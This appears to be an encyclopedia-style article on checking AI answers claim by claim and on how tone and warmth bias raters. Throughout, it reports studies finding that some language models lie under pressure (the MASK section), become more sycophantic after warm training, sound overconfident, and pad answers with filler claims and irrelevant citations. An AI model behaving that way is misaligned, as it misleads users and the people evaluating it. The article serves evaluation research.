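# Checking the claims in AI answers one by one, as a measure of substance apart from manner

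## Substance, manner and the checking of claims

Claim checking is a method of scoring a text by its factual content. An evaluator splits the text into short statements, looks for evidence on each one, and reports the share that the evidence supports. Researchers use it mainly on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because their longer answers often mix true and false statements. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that fluent text can still be unreliable, and that the unsupported parts are hard to spot when a reader judges the answer as a whole.

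Judging the answer as a whole is the simpler method. A person reads it and gives it one score, or reads two answers and picks the better one. This overall rating (some papers say "holistic rating") depends on both substance and manner. Substance is what the answer says about the world, and manner is how it says it, including its tone, confidence, warmth and fluency.

### Why one score mixes the two

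Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, examined what goes into an overall rating. One group of paid annotators scored 900 texts, most of them written by models, from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. A different group marked the same texts for ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition, or refusing a reasonable request. A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusals lowered it the most, and factual errors lowered it by much less. This is probably because annotators look for shortcuts, and they can see at a glance whether a text is fluent but have to look up a date to check it.

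Asking raters about accuracy directly doesn't fully fix this. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues slipped in answers that the same model had written to a different request. Such an answer is off topic, but there is no reason for it to contain more falsehoods. Annotators marked it down for factual errors anyway. The authors suspect that people form a general impression first and let it colour the specific judgments. (An assertive tone also made annotators miss more factual errors.)

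Replacing human raters with a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answer, does not help much either. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), judge models showed a skew of roughly 75 to 85% towards sycophantic answers, compared with about 50% for human raters.

### Subtracting manner from the votes

One response is to keep the overall ratings and use statistics to remove the effect of manner. Chatbot Arena, a public website, ranks models by letting users vote between two answers. In 2024, some small models ranked surprisingly near the top of its leaderboard. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, illustrate the difficulty with two imaginary models, one that gives correct but terse answers and another that gives weaker answers that are long, flowery and nicely formatted. A single score can't show which is better, because the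 first model is stronger in substance and the second in manner.

Their fix was to add style to the formula behind the ranking. In the ordinary version each model has a strength $\beta$, and the chance that the left-hand answer wins depends on the difference between the two strengths. The corrected version has one more term:

$$P(\text{left wins}) = \sigma(\beta_{\text{left}} - \beta_{\text{right}} + \gamma \cdot z)$$

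Here $z$ records how the two answers differ in length and in their use of headers, bold text and lists, $\gamma$ is the estimated weight voters give those features, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability. The length term is the difference in length divided by the sum, so a 20-word difference counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 words than between answers of 500 and 520. Length mattered far more than formatting. When the formula included style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. A follow-up, Arena's *Sentiment Control*, added emoji and emotional tone, and the ranking changed again. *MedArena* (2026) applies the same kind of correction to clinicians' preferences, so the concern about style applies to expert raters too.

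Correcting votes for length and other counted features is useful, but it measures substance only as whatever remains after those features are removed. That remainder still includes any features of manner that nobody counted. Some features also belong to both manner and substance. A worked explanation makes an answer longer and may also make it better, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A more basic limit is that the data are still votes, so if voters didn't notice that a date was wrong, correcting for length won't recover the error.

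The alternative is to measure substance directly, which has a close parallel in research on human lie detection. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, distinguishes cues (single behaviours that an observer can count, such as looking away), demeanor (the bundle of cues that makes someone seem confident, friendly or authentic) and content (the meaning of what the person says). Levine advises interviewers to ignore cues and demeanor, listen to the content, and check whatever details they can. For written answers, "sincerity cue" can refer to any feature of manner that makes a speaker seem honest or well-meaning, whether or not the content is true. However, Levine also insists on reading content in its context, and a list of isolated claims loses much of that context.

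### One set of facts, two answers

Suppose someone asks two chatbots about the Panama Canal. Both answers here are invented. The first is warm and assured:

> What a wonderful thing to be curious about! The Panama Canal joins the Atlantic and Pacific Oceans. A French company began digging it in the 1880s, and it opened in 1914. Ships on the canal pass through locks, and they cross Gatun Lake on the way. The United States handed control of the canal to Panama in 1989. I loved answering this one, so do ask me more!

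The other is flat and hesitant:

> Um, right. The Panama Canal. It joins the Atlantic and Pacific Oceans. A French company, er, began digging it in the 1880s. It opened in 1914. Ships on the canal pass through locks. They cross, um, Gatun Lake on the way. The United States handed control of the canal to Panama in 1989. Sorry, that came out clumsily.

Many readers would trust the first more. The claims, however, are the same:

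| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The Panama Canal joins the Atlantic and Pacific Oceans. | Supported |
| A French company began digging the Panama Canal in the 1880s. | Supported |
| The Panama Canal opened in 1914. | Supported |
| Ships on the Panama Canal pass through locks. | Supported |
| Ships on the Panama Canal cross Gatun Lake. | Supported |
| The United States handed control of the Panama Canal to Panama in 1989. | Not supported |

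The Panama Canal was handed over at the end of 1999, so each answer has five of its six claims right and scores 83%, whatever impression it leaves. The compliment, the "um" and the apology are not counted because none of them is a checkable claim about the canal.

The second speaker in the example sounds unsure but never uses a hedge, a word or phrase such as "probably" or "may have" that lowers the stated certainty of a claim. The example omits hedges on purpose because they change what the speaker is asserting. "Probably in 1989" is a different claim from "in 1989", and arguably a less bad one, so confidence is partly a matter of substance. *Truthful AI* (2021), a proposal for standards on what AI systems may assert, allows that even a statement more likely true than not could be unacceptable if its wording suggested far more confidence than it deserved.

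### The four steps

The procedure behind the table has become fairly standard:

1. Claim extraction turns the text into a list of claims, each a short statement that carries one piece of information and makes sense on its own.
2. A search finds passages that bear on each claim in a knowledge source, the body of text that serves as the reference, such as Wikipedia or web search results.
3. A verifier, which can be a person or a model, decides whether those passages support the claim.
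4. The evaluator adds up the verdicts, usually as factual precision, the share of the answer's claims that the knowledge source supports.

Much of this vocabulary comes from *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which uses "atomic fact" where others use "claim". *DecMetrics* (2025) treats "atomic fact", "atomic proposition" and "atomic claim" as synonyms. *FACTSCORE* uses a unit smaller than the sentence because sentences mix truth and error. In its data, ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences combined supported and unsupported ones. Whole answers are an even worse unit. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) splits answers because the correct content around an isolated error obscures the error.

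Automated versions differ mostly in how they organise the work, and *ElementCheck* (2026) describes several. SAFE has a language model split the answer into facts and search the web for each one. VeriScore extracts only verifiable statements, so it leaves out "What a wonderful thing to be curious about!" from the canal answer.

The score of 5/6 is less reliable than it looks, because it depends on how the claims are extracted. If a program splits the first claim into "joins the Atlantic" and "joins the Pacific", there are seven claims, six of them supported, and the score rises to 86% with no change to the answer. *DecMetrics* makes the general point that scores can depend on the splitting. An extractor can also correct mistakes in the answer. It might replace the wrong date with "1999" in its list, and the error would then go unchecked. *Decomposed Entailment* has its extractor copy claims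 word for word to prevent this.

On current evidence, the verifier is the bigger worry. Zheng and colleagues measured how often verifiers accept claims that the reference labels mark as unsupported. Without a search tool, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 69% of them on one test set and 42% on another. Systems that could search generally did better, but they still accepted between 36% and 66%, depending on the system and the test set. A verifier like that could easily accept "1989" and give both canal answers a perfect score. The two answers would still tie, as long as the verifier saw only the claims and not the prose around them.

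Precision also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. An answer consisting of the single sentence "The Panama Canal opened in 1914" scores 100%. Precision therefore needs to be paired with completeness (also called recall), which is how much of what an answer should contain it does contain. Min and colleagues say that their score ignores completeness, and that a model can raise the score by writing less. A model can also raise it by adding filler claims, which are true, supported statements that don't address the question, because they reduce the share of claims that are wrong.

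OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart for the GPT-5 generation of models, helps avoid some of this by giving three figures for each model.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with at least one major incorrect claim | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
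| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

In the bottom two rows, o3 does very slightly better than GPT-4o on the share of incorrect claims but worse on the share of answers with a major error. The gaps are small, but they illustrate that counting incorrect claims gives a trivial error the same weight as a serious one.

### Truth, belief and apparent sincerity

People often praise an answer as "honest" when they mean that it is accurate or sounds candid. Whether a claim is true, whether the speaker believes it, and whether the speaker seems sincere are separate questions.

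*Truthful AI* calls a system truthful if what it states is true, honest if it states only what it believes, and undeluded if what it believes is true. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines truthfulness and honesty exactly for a system that answers questions about the value of some variable $Y$. The answer $y$ is truthful if and only if $Y = y$ in the actual world. It is honest if and only if $y$ is the value that the system considers most probable, given what it has observed. The paper's example is an AI weather reporter that receives readings for temperature, rainfall and wind but not for sunshine, so it can only infer whether the sun was out. If it reports its best guess, its answer is honest, even if the guess is wrong and the answer is therefore untruthful.

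Among people, too, a statement can be false without being a lie, or true and still a lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives an example of each. A speaker who says that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and believes it, isn't lying even if there are no weapons. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, which he believes is false. The comrade happens to be there, so the statement is true, but by the traditional definition the prisoner has still lied.

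Claim checking fails the sincere error about the weapons and passes the prisoner's insincere truth because it compares the statement with the evidence and ignores the speaker. *Truthful AI* argues for standards that likewise disregard why a system made a statement and how any particular listener reacts to it. Part of the reason is that an outsider can check a statement against the world, but it is unclear how anyone would establish what an arbitrary AI system believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers can't tell what, if anything, a model takes to be true.

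Testing for honesty requires a different experiment. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked models about the same fact twice, once neutrally, to find out what the model believes, and once in a situation that gives it a reason to say something false. If the two answers conflict, the model has lied. Comparing the neutral answer with the facts gives a separate measure of accuracy. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Those models are now old, and the exact rates have probably changed. But the result is evidence against treating factual scores as honesty scores, a practice that Ren and colleagues complain is common among developers.

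Levine concludes that, for most people, how honest they seem is uncorrelated with how honest they are. It's hard to see why a chatbot's friendly tone would be better evidence of honesty.

Claim checking has a narrow purpose, and how well it serves that purpose is an open question. Extracting the claims still requires reading the answer, and a confident or warm style might influence the result at that stage, so the method may not fully escape sincerity cues. It can also miss faults, since every claim in an answer can be true while the framing misleads, an important fact is absent, or the reasoning is bad. An overall rating may register some of those faults, but it is unclear how to combine the two measures without manner affecting the result again.

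## How confident and warm answers sway people who rate them

Raters give factual errors little weight when they score an answer overall. Hosking and colleagues also found that raters miss most of the factual errors in answers that sound confident, even when asked to look for them.

### Asking raters about the facts

Their first experiment covered 900 texts and ten kinds of error. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, written by four language models or by people. Six kinds of error lowered the overall score in the regression. The other four each appeared in under 1% of texts, too few for the regression to show much about their effect. Factual errors were among the six, but checkers agreed less about them than about refusals, scoring 0.64 and 0.94 respectively on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

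Hosking and colleagues asked these checkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google and to judge each kind of error separately, so that correct but irrelevant information would still pass on factuality. The mismatched answers fit that description almost exactly, but the checkers still marked them down on factuality.

The pay may explain some of this. Checkers earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay across all the experiments was over £13 an hour. If the error-checking task paid at a similar rate, a typical checker spent under three minutes reading both answers and looking for ten kinds of error in each. That probably left little time to check claims on Wikipedia.

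The checkers also gave each answer an overall score, and those scores tracked the errors more closely than scores from people who never saw the list. A checklist makes raters give errors more weight, but they still aren't very good at finding them.

### Assertive and hesitant answers

In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of the answers by adding an instruction to the request. One version asked for an authoritative, assertive and persuasive answer, as if from someone very knowledgeable. Another asked for a cautious, defensive and uncertain answer, as if from someone unfamiliar with the topic. Two more versions asked for simple or complex language, and some requests had no added instruction. This produced 1,500 answers. One group of raters gave overall scores, another looked for errors, and a third judged how assertive and complex each answer was. None of them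 saw the instructions.

Changing an answer's tone might also change how many errors it actually contains, so the researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. The figures below exclude answers in which the model refused the request.

| Tone | Answers with a factual error, according to raters | Answers with a factual error, according to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
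| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters found factual errors in hesitant answers about three times as often as in assertive ones, while the authors found them half as often in hesitant answers as in assertive ones. The raters' counts therefore put the two tones in the wrong order for accuracy.

The authors' figures are rough. Three hundred answers over five conditions is about 60 per condition, so 24.6% is about 14 assertive answers and 12.5% is about 6 hesitant ones. Hosking and colleagues also admit that their labels aren't strictly unbiased. The true gap between the tones could be quite a bit smaller than the measured one. But the raters' shortfall on assertive answers (2.2% against 24.6%) is too large to attribute to a small sample.

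Lack of time to look things up can't be the whole explanation, because something similar happened with repetition, which anyone can spot without leaving the page. Raters found repetition in 1.2% of the assertive answers, and the authors found it in 10.5%. For hesitant answers the figures were 2.3% and 4.2%. People may simply read assertive text less critically. (Raters also missed a lot of repetition in answers with complex wording, so assertiveness isn't the only feature that does this.)

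Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores, but the correlation alone can't show whether sounding assertive raises the score or good answers tend to sound assertive. The hidden instructions are somewhat better evidence that tone affects scores, because answers written under the hesitant instruction scored lowest. But that instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and raters penalize refusals most, so tone may not account for the whole drop.

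The models in this experiment are long obsolete, but the result is mostly about the people, and there's no obvious reason to think they have become better at judging answers since 2023. The result matters beyond rankings because developers also use such ratings to train models, which can reward convincing wrong answers.

A confident tone can be a poor reason to trust an answer, because models may sound confident even when they are uncertain. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) tested this on political statements in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*. They built a tool that scores how assertive a text sounds, and compared its scores with the model's internal certainty, roughly the probability it assigns to its own verdict. The two were only weakly related, and the model's explanations still sounded much too sure when its internal certainty was low.

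### Tone can change the facts as well

The two Panama Canal answers made identical claims by design, but a real model that changes its tone usually changes some of its claims too. Hosking and colleagues give an example in which the model Command 52B explains how to make sloe gin. With no instruction about tone, it produced a recipe with cinnamon and cloves. The assertive version was a different recipe that involved boiling and simmering the ingredients. The hesitant version opened with a disclaimer about not knowing much about sloe gin, then described how to make ordinary gin. A rater who prefers the assertive answer to the hesitant one may be responding to its tone, or to the fact that it gives a recipe for sloe gin and the hesitant one doesn't.

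The hesitant answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. That alone might explain why the authors found fewer errors in them. Suppose that every claim, in either tone, has a 2.8% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that an answer with $n$ claims contains at least one error is then

$$1 - (1 - 0.028)^n$$

which is 25% for ten claims and 13% for five. These invented numbers nearly reproduce the authors' figures for assertive and hesitant answers, with no difference at all in how reliable the individual claims are. A yes-or-no mark for each answer can't distinguish this from a real improvement in accuracy.

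### Training a model to be warm

The main evidence on warmth comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). The paper tested whether warmth makes a model's answers less accurate, not whether it makes raters more forgiving.

The 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* describes an experiment on five models, the largest of them GPT-4o. The researchers trained the models further on 1,617 real chatbot conversations in which GPT-4o had rewritten every reply to sound warmer. The rewriting instructions, which the preprint includes, required GPT-4o to keep all factual details and change only the style. The original and warm models then answered the same questions on trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the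 researchers validated its grades against human ones.

On average, warm training raised error rates by 7.4 percentage points on plain questions, by 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, and by 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. The headline figure of 10 to 30 points therefore seems to describe the harder conditions and the worst-affected models.

One answer in the preprint also suggests that this kind of test can miss errors. Asked which North African country Yves Saint Laurent was born in, a warm version of Qwen-32B correctly gave Algeria, but added as a "fun fact" that his family moved to France when he was six months old. He actually grew up in Oran and left for Paris as a teenager. Since the question concerns only the country, a grader could reasonably mark the whole answer correct.

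To test whether further training damages a model whatever the tone, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm answers were also shorter, but adjusting for length barely changed the effect of warmth (from 7.4 points to 7.0).

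Shi, Mehreen and colleagues replied in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026) that this comparison lacks a neutral version. They rebuilt the training set with more conversations (15,870) and trained three small models on it, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites. Three of their tests draw on the same question sets as the earlier study. The numbers below are changes in accuracy from the untrained model, in percentage points.

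| Model | TruthfulQA, original replies | TruthfulQA, warm replies | TriviaQA, original replies | TriviaQA, warm replies | MedQA, original replies | MedQA, warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −9 | −9 | −2 | −6 | −2 | −3 |
| Qwen3-8B | −9 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −3 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | −3 | −2 | −14 | −5 | −10 | −9 |

Accuracy fell by a simple average of 6.3 points with the original replies and 5.9 with the warm ones. These losses are about as large as in the original study, but warmth made little difference to the average. Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to the mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual tests. The result seriously weakens the claim that warmth caused the losses, at least in models of this size. Ibrahim and colleagues' own results hint at the same problem, because their smallest model was the only one that also got noticeably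 worse at a general knowledge test after warm training.

The reply doesn't rule out warmth as a cause, though. If training on the conversations were enough to lower accuracy, training on cold versions of them should have lowered it too, and it mostly didn't. Cold replies are short and direct, which might help on factual tests, so the cold models aren't a neutral comparison. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations, which gave their models more opportunity to forget things. And training data can't explain some of their own results, which involved no training. When they instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm, using the instruction from the earlier study, its TriviaQA score fell from 73% to 62%.

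Ibrahim and colleagues can show that warm training does more harm than cold training, but not how much harm a neutral version would do. Shi and colleagues can show that small models lose accuracy without added warmth. Their main tests leave out users who state a wrong factual belief, where Ibrahim and colleagues found some of their largest effects. The sycophancy test by Shi and colleagues, which measures how often a model sides with the user, uses matters of opinion such as philosophy and politics.

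The most useful result in the reply may be that the loss in accuracy is avoidable. With 4,803 training examples that resembled the tests, warm training changed scores on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA by at most 3 points. But the same models still did 9 to 23 points worse on the MASK honesty benchmark. Warmth probably does reduce accuracy in some setups, by an amount that depends heavily on the model, the training data and the question.

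### Useful answers with poor citations

Search engines that write their own answers allow a more direct comparison between how good an answer seems and how well its sources support it. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) put 1,450 queries to each of four such engines. A paid annotator rated how fluent and helpful each answer was before checking the cited pages. On average, 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (citation precision), but citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. Many of the remaining sentences had no citations.

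| Search engine | Perceived usefulness (1 to 5) | Citations that support their sentence | Sentences with full support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| perplexity.ai | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |

YouChat had the highest usefulness score, even though only one in nine of its sentences had full support. Usefulness and citation precision had a correlation of −0.96, but that is based on only four engines, whose usefulness scores differed by less than 0.3 on a five-point scale.

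Liu and colleagues' explanation is that some engines copy or closely paraphrase the pages they cite, not that the annotators were simply gullible. Copied text nearly always matches its source, which raises citation precision, but the text may not answer the question. For a query about whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution and cited them accurately. This well-supported answer made of filler claims didn't fool the annotators, who gave it a low score for usefulness, though it would have scored well on a measure of support alone.

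The audit also measures whether a reader can verify an answer, which is different from measuring whether the answer is true. A correct sentence can lack a citation, and one that matches its source can repeat the source's mistake.

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) give better evidence that people respond to the mere appearance of good sourcing. They collected about 12,000 votes comparing pairs of AI search answers and estimated which features went with winning, using the same kind of formula as Chatbot Arena's style correction. For about 800 conversations, they also had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. Irrelevant citations went with almost as large an advantage (a coefficient of 0.273) as supporting ones (0.285). Miroyan and colleagues stress that this is only a correlation, and answers with more irrelevant citations might have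 been better in other ways.

Not all raters behave like this. *SciArena* (2025), which collects votes on answers about scientific literature, found a clear preference for relevant, correctly attributed citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), people who compared research answers preferred fewer citations and penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. Readers can notice such a mismatch without opening any sources, so the penalty is weaker evidence of careful checking. In the same data, a difference in length still shifted the win rate by 21.4 points, while the measured difference in content had no significant effect. It seems plausible that people who know a subject are harder to impress with irrelevant links, but they may still favour the longer answer.

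### Scoring manner and support separately

An audit can avoid some of these problems by scoring tone and evidence separately. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did this for nine AI search and research tools, using 303 questions. A language model split each answer into statements and set aside those that didn't help answer the question. It then compared each remaining statement with every source the tool listed. A statement counted as unsupported if none of the sources supported it.

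For the 168 questions on debated topics, the model also rated how confident the answer sounded, from 1 to 5. An answer counts as overconfident if it has the top confidence score and presents only one side. These are the results from August 2025 for six of the settings:

| Tool | Overconfident answers | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 15.2% | 12.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 11.2% | 53.6% |
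| GPT-5 web search | 16.4% | 58.9% |
| YouChat deep research | 19.6% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 0.0% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 5.6% | 97.5% |

The two tools with the fewest overconfident answers had the most unsupported statements. A reader who took a measured tone as a sign of careful sourcing would have picked the worst tools for evidence. Six rows are too few to establish a general pattern, but they show that a tool can do well on one score and terribly on the other. Copilot's score of zero for overconfidence depends on how the term is defined. Its answers on debated topics were one-sided 95% of the time, but none sounded confident enough to count as overconfident.

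Some of the audit's exact percentages are questionable. Perplexity averaged about six citations per answer, and 58% of its citations were accurate, yet only 2.5% of its relevant statements were scored as having any support. These figures are hard to reconcile unless nearly all of the accurate citations were attached to irrelevant statements. The support scores were also less reliable than the confidence scores. On samples of 100, the language model's judgments had a correlation of 0.62 with human ones for support, compared with 0.72 for confidence.

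The problem persists, though products have changed since August 2025. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a test on 100 real research tasks in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy, the two weakest areas in the test.

### Taking the impression out of the score

Evaluators could measure how assertive or warm each answer is and subtract the effect of tone from the ratings, as Arena does with length and formatting. But tone and accuracy can change together, as they seem to have done in the assertiveness experiment, so this could remove real differences in accuracy along with the bias. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained annotators with an incentive to be careful, or combining several people's judgments. Both would probably help, but averaging doesn't remove a bias that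 most raters share.

A more promising approach is to count errors in a way that minimizes the influence of tone. This means checking each claim against a source, since raters who were asked in general terms to look for mistakes in assertive answers found them at a tenth of the rate that the authors did. It also means counting claims as well as flawed answers, because otherwise a model could look more accurate just by writing less.

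## Biographies checked fact by fact

Most claim-checking methods now in use follow the pattern of FActScore, which Min and colleagues tested on short biographies in 2023. Biographies suit this kind of checking because they consist mostly of specific statements about things someone can look up, such as birthplaces, jobs and film credits. They also range from easy to hard, since a model has usually been trained on a lot of text about a head of state and very little about an obscure baseball pitcher.

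### From a biography to a percentage

The researchers sampled 183 people with Wikipedia pages, spread across four world regions and five levels of fame. They asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and Perplexity for a biography of each person. Only Perplexity searched the web. They excluded refusals.

InstructGPT then drafted a list of claims for each biography, and human annotators corrected the list. The annotators merged claims in 34% of cases and split them further in 18%, so the model tended to cut the text too finely. Next, freelance fact-checkers who had passed a two-hour test compared each claim with the English Wikipedia and gave it one of three labels:

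- "Supported" means that Wikipedia backs the claim.
- "Not supported" means that Wikipedia contradicts the claim or doesn't mention it.
- "Irrelevant" means that the claim has nothing to do with the person, or that it only matters if some other, unsupported claim is true.

One biography listed *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* among Ylona Garcia's television appearances. The checkers marked the claim that she appeared in the series as not supported, and the claim that the series is a TV show as irrelevant. Another system, asked about John Estes, wrote a sentence about an actor named William Estes. Every claim in that sentence was irrelevant, whether or not it was accurate.

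The score for one biography $y$ is the share of its claims that the source supports:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

Here $A_y$ is the list of claims, $C$ is the knowledge source, and the bracket is 1 if the claim is supported and 0 otherwise. A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the biographies it wrote, so refusals don't lower the score.

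| System | Requests answered | Claims per biography | FActScore | Approximate score without irrelevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 26.3 | 42.5% | 49% |
| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 34.7 | 58.3% | 65% |
| Perplexity | 90.7% | 40.8 | 71.5% | 85% |

The last column isn't in the paper but is calculated from its label counts, which imply that the official scores count irrelevant claims as failures. Perplexity's score rises the most when these claims are excluded, because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person. About a quarter of its biographies contained such sentences, compared with around 1% for the other two systems. Counting irrelevant claims as failures seems reasonable, since it stops a system from raising its score with filler. But it also makes 71.5% a poor estimate of how often Perplexity's statements were true.

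These results are old, but some of the patterns are still informative. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most famous people to 16% for the least famous. All three systems made more errors towards the end of a biography than at the beginning, which a test made up of short questions would not show. Perplexity's citations did not indicate accuracy either, since they appeared in 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

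### What the formula assumes

Min and colleagues list three assumptions behind the formula: that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself.

The assumption about disputes mostly held for biographies. Two people checked a tenth of the data and agreed on 96% of the labels for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for Perplexity. About 70% of their disagreements were over cases open to debate, and most of the rest were plain mistakes. For example, Gerhard Fischer's Wikipedia page is titled "Gerhard Fischer (inventor)" because of his metal detector, but Alexander Graham Bell had invented one decades earlier, and Fischer's contribution was to sell them. Whether Wikipedia supports "Gerhard Fischer is an inventor" depends on how strict the checker is. Claims about politics or the causes of a war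 would presumably produce far more such disputes.

Wikipedia sometimes contradicts itself. For example, it gave both 2008 and 2009 as the year Tim Fischer became Australia's ambassador to the Holy See. It also has gaps. The researchers searched the whole web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about little-known people and found support for 3, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere. The effect of these gaps is fairly small, but they can only lower a model's score.

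The paper defines the score relative to a source that users trust and does not claim to measure absolute truth. This makes the score easier to interpret, but it also means that a biography's score can change with the source.

Equal weighting is the hardest of the assumptions to defend, since some errors matter much more than others.

### Right on average, wrong on single claims

Checking by hand cost $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version. InstructGPT splits the text into claims, a search tool fetches five passages from the person's Wikipedia page, and a language model judges whether each claim is true or false. One variant accepts a claim only if it also passes a second test, which hides each word of the claim in turn and measures how well a text-lookup model can predict the hidden word.

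The abstract puts the error of the automatic version at under 2 percentage points. That is true only if the user picks the best variant for each system. These are the estimates from the two variants that the researchers recommend:

| Who checked the claims | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Llama-based verifier with the second test | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
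| ChatGPT as verifier | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |

Someone testing a new model has no human score to compare against, so they can't know which row to believe. The paper advises running both.

ChatGPT was better than the Llama-based verifier at spotting unsupported claims in the output of all three systems, yet its estimate of the average was worse for two of them. ChatGPT's mistakes were mostly accepting claims it should have rejected. The Llama-based verifier made more mistakes, but they went in both directions and largely cancelled out.

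Suppose a model makes 100 claims, of which 60 have support. One verifier wrongly accepts 8 of the 40 unsupported claims and makes no other mistakes, so it reports that 68% are supported. Another wrongly accepts 12 unsupported claims and wrongly rejects 12 supported ones. These errors cancel out, so it reports the correct figure of 60% despite making three times as many mistakes.

The cancellation depends on the model under test. If $p$ is the true precision, $a$ is the share of unsupported claims that the verifier accepts and $r$ is the share of supported claims that it rejects, then

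$$\text{reported precision} = p(1 - r) + (1 - p)a$$

For the erratic verifier, $a$ is 0.3 and $r$ is 0.2. On a better model with a true precision of 95%, it reports 77.5%, while the lenient verifier reports 96%. Similar errors probably explain why the Llama-based verifier's estimates were close for the two weaker systems but about 10 points too low for Perplexity.

This may not matter much for ranking models. Both recommended variants ranked the three systems correctly, and their scores had a correlation of 0.99 across 12 models and one collection of human-written biographies. The human-written biographies scored well above the models' biographies. But an accurate average does little to help a reader find the wrong sentence in a particular answer.

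In a sample of 30 mistakes by the ChatGPT verifier, 70% occurred because the fetched passages contained no direct evidence. This is hard to avoid for a claim that an actor appeared in a film, for example, because the evidence against it may be that the whole page never mentions the film. Verifiers can also be biased. Several versions labeled the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian as true, apparently because of his name, although Wikipedia describes him as a Canadian architect.

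### Checking claims against the web

FActScore works less well on text that isn't a biography. Its extraction step can leave pronouns in place, and a claim such as "His notable film credits include *The Game*" is useless as a search query unless the verifier already has his name. The extraction step also keeps everything, including opinions and hypothetical examples, which then count as unsupported.

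SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, addresses both problems. It splits a text using nearly the same instructions as FActScore, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, and drops claims that it considers irrelevant to the question. It uses Google instead of Wikipedia. Web search covers much more than an encyclopedia and includes recent events, but search results change, so the same answer could score differently a month later. According to *HalluLens* (2025), the original version ran on GPT-3.5, a weak model by 2025 standards.

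Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, object that SAFE's developers evaluated it only on FActScore's biographies, which is weak evidence that it works on anything else. They also found that its relevance filter discarded checkable claims. Their annotators noticed that SAFE split text too finely. It produced four claims from one description of a museum: Longwood House is a place, it is a Napoleonic museum, it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and it is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world. Other extracted claims were trivial ("3.2 is a number") or had no conceivable source ("My grandpa assembled a TV").

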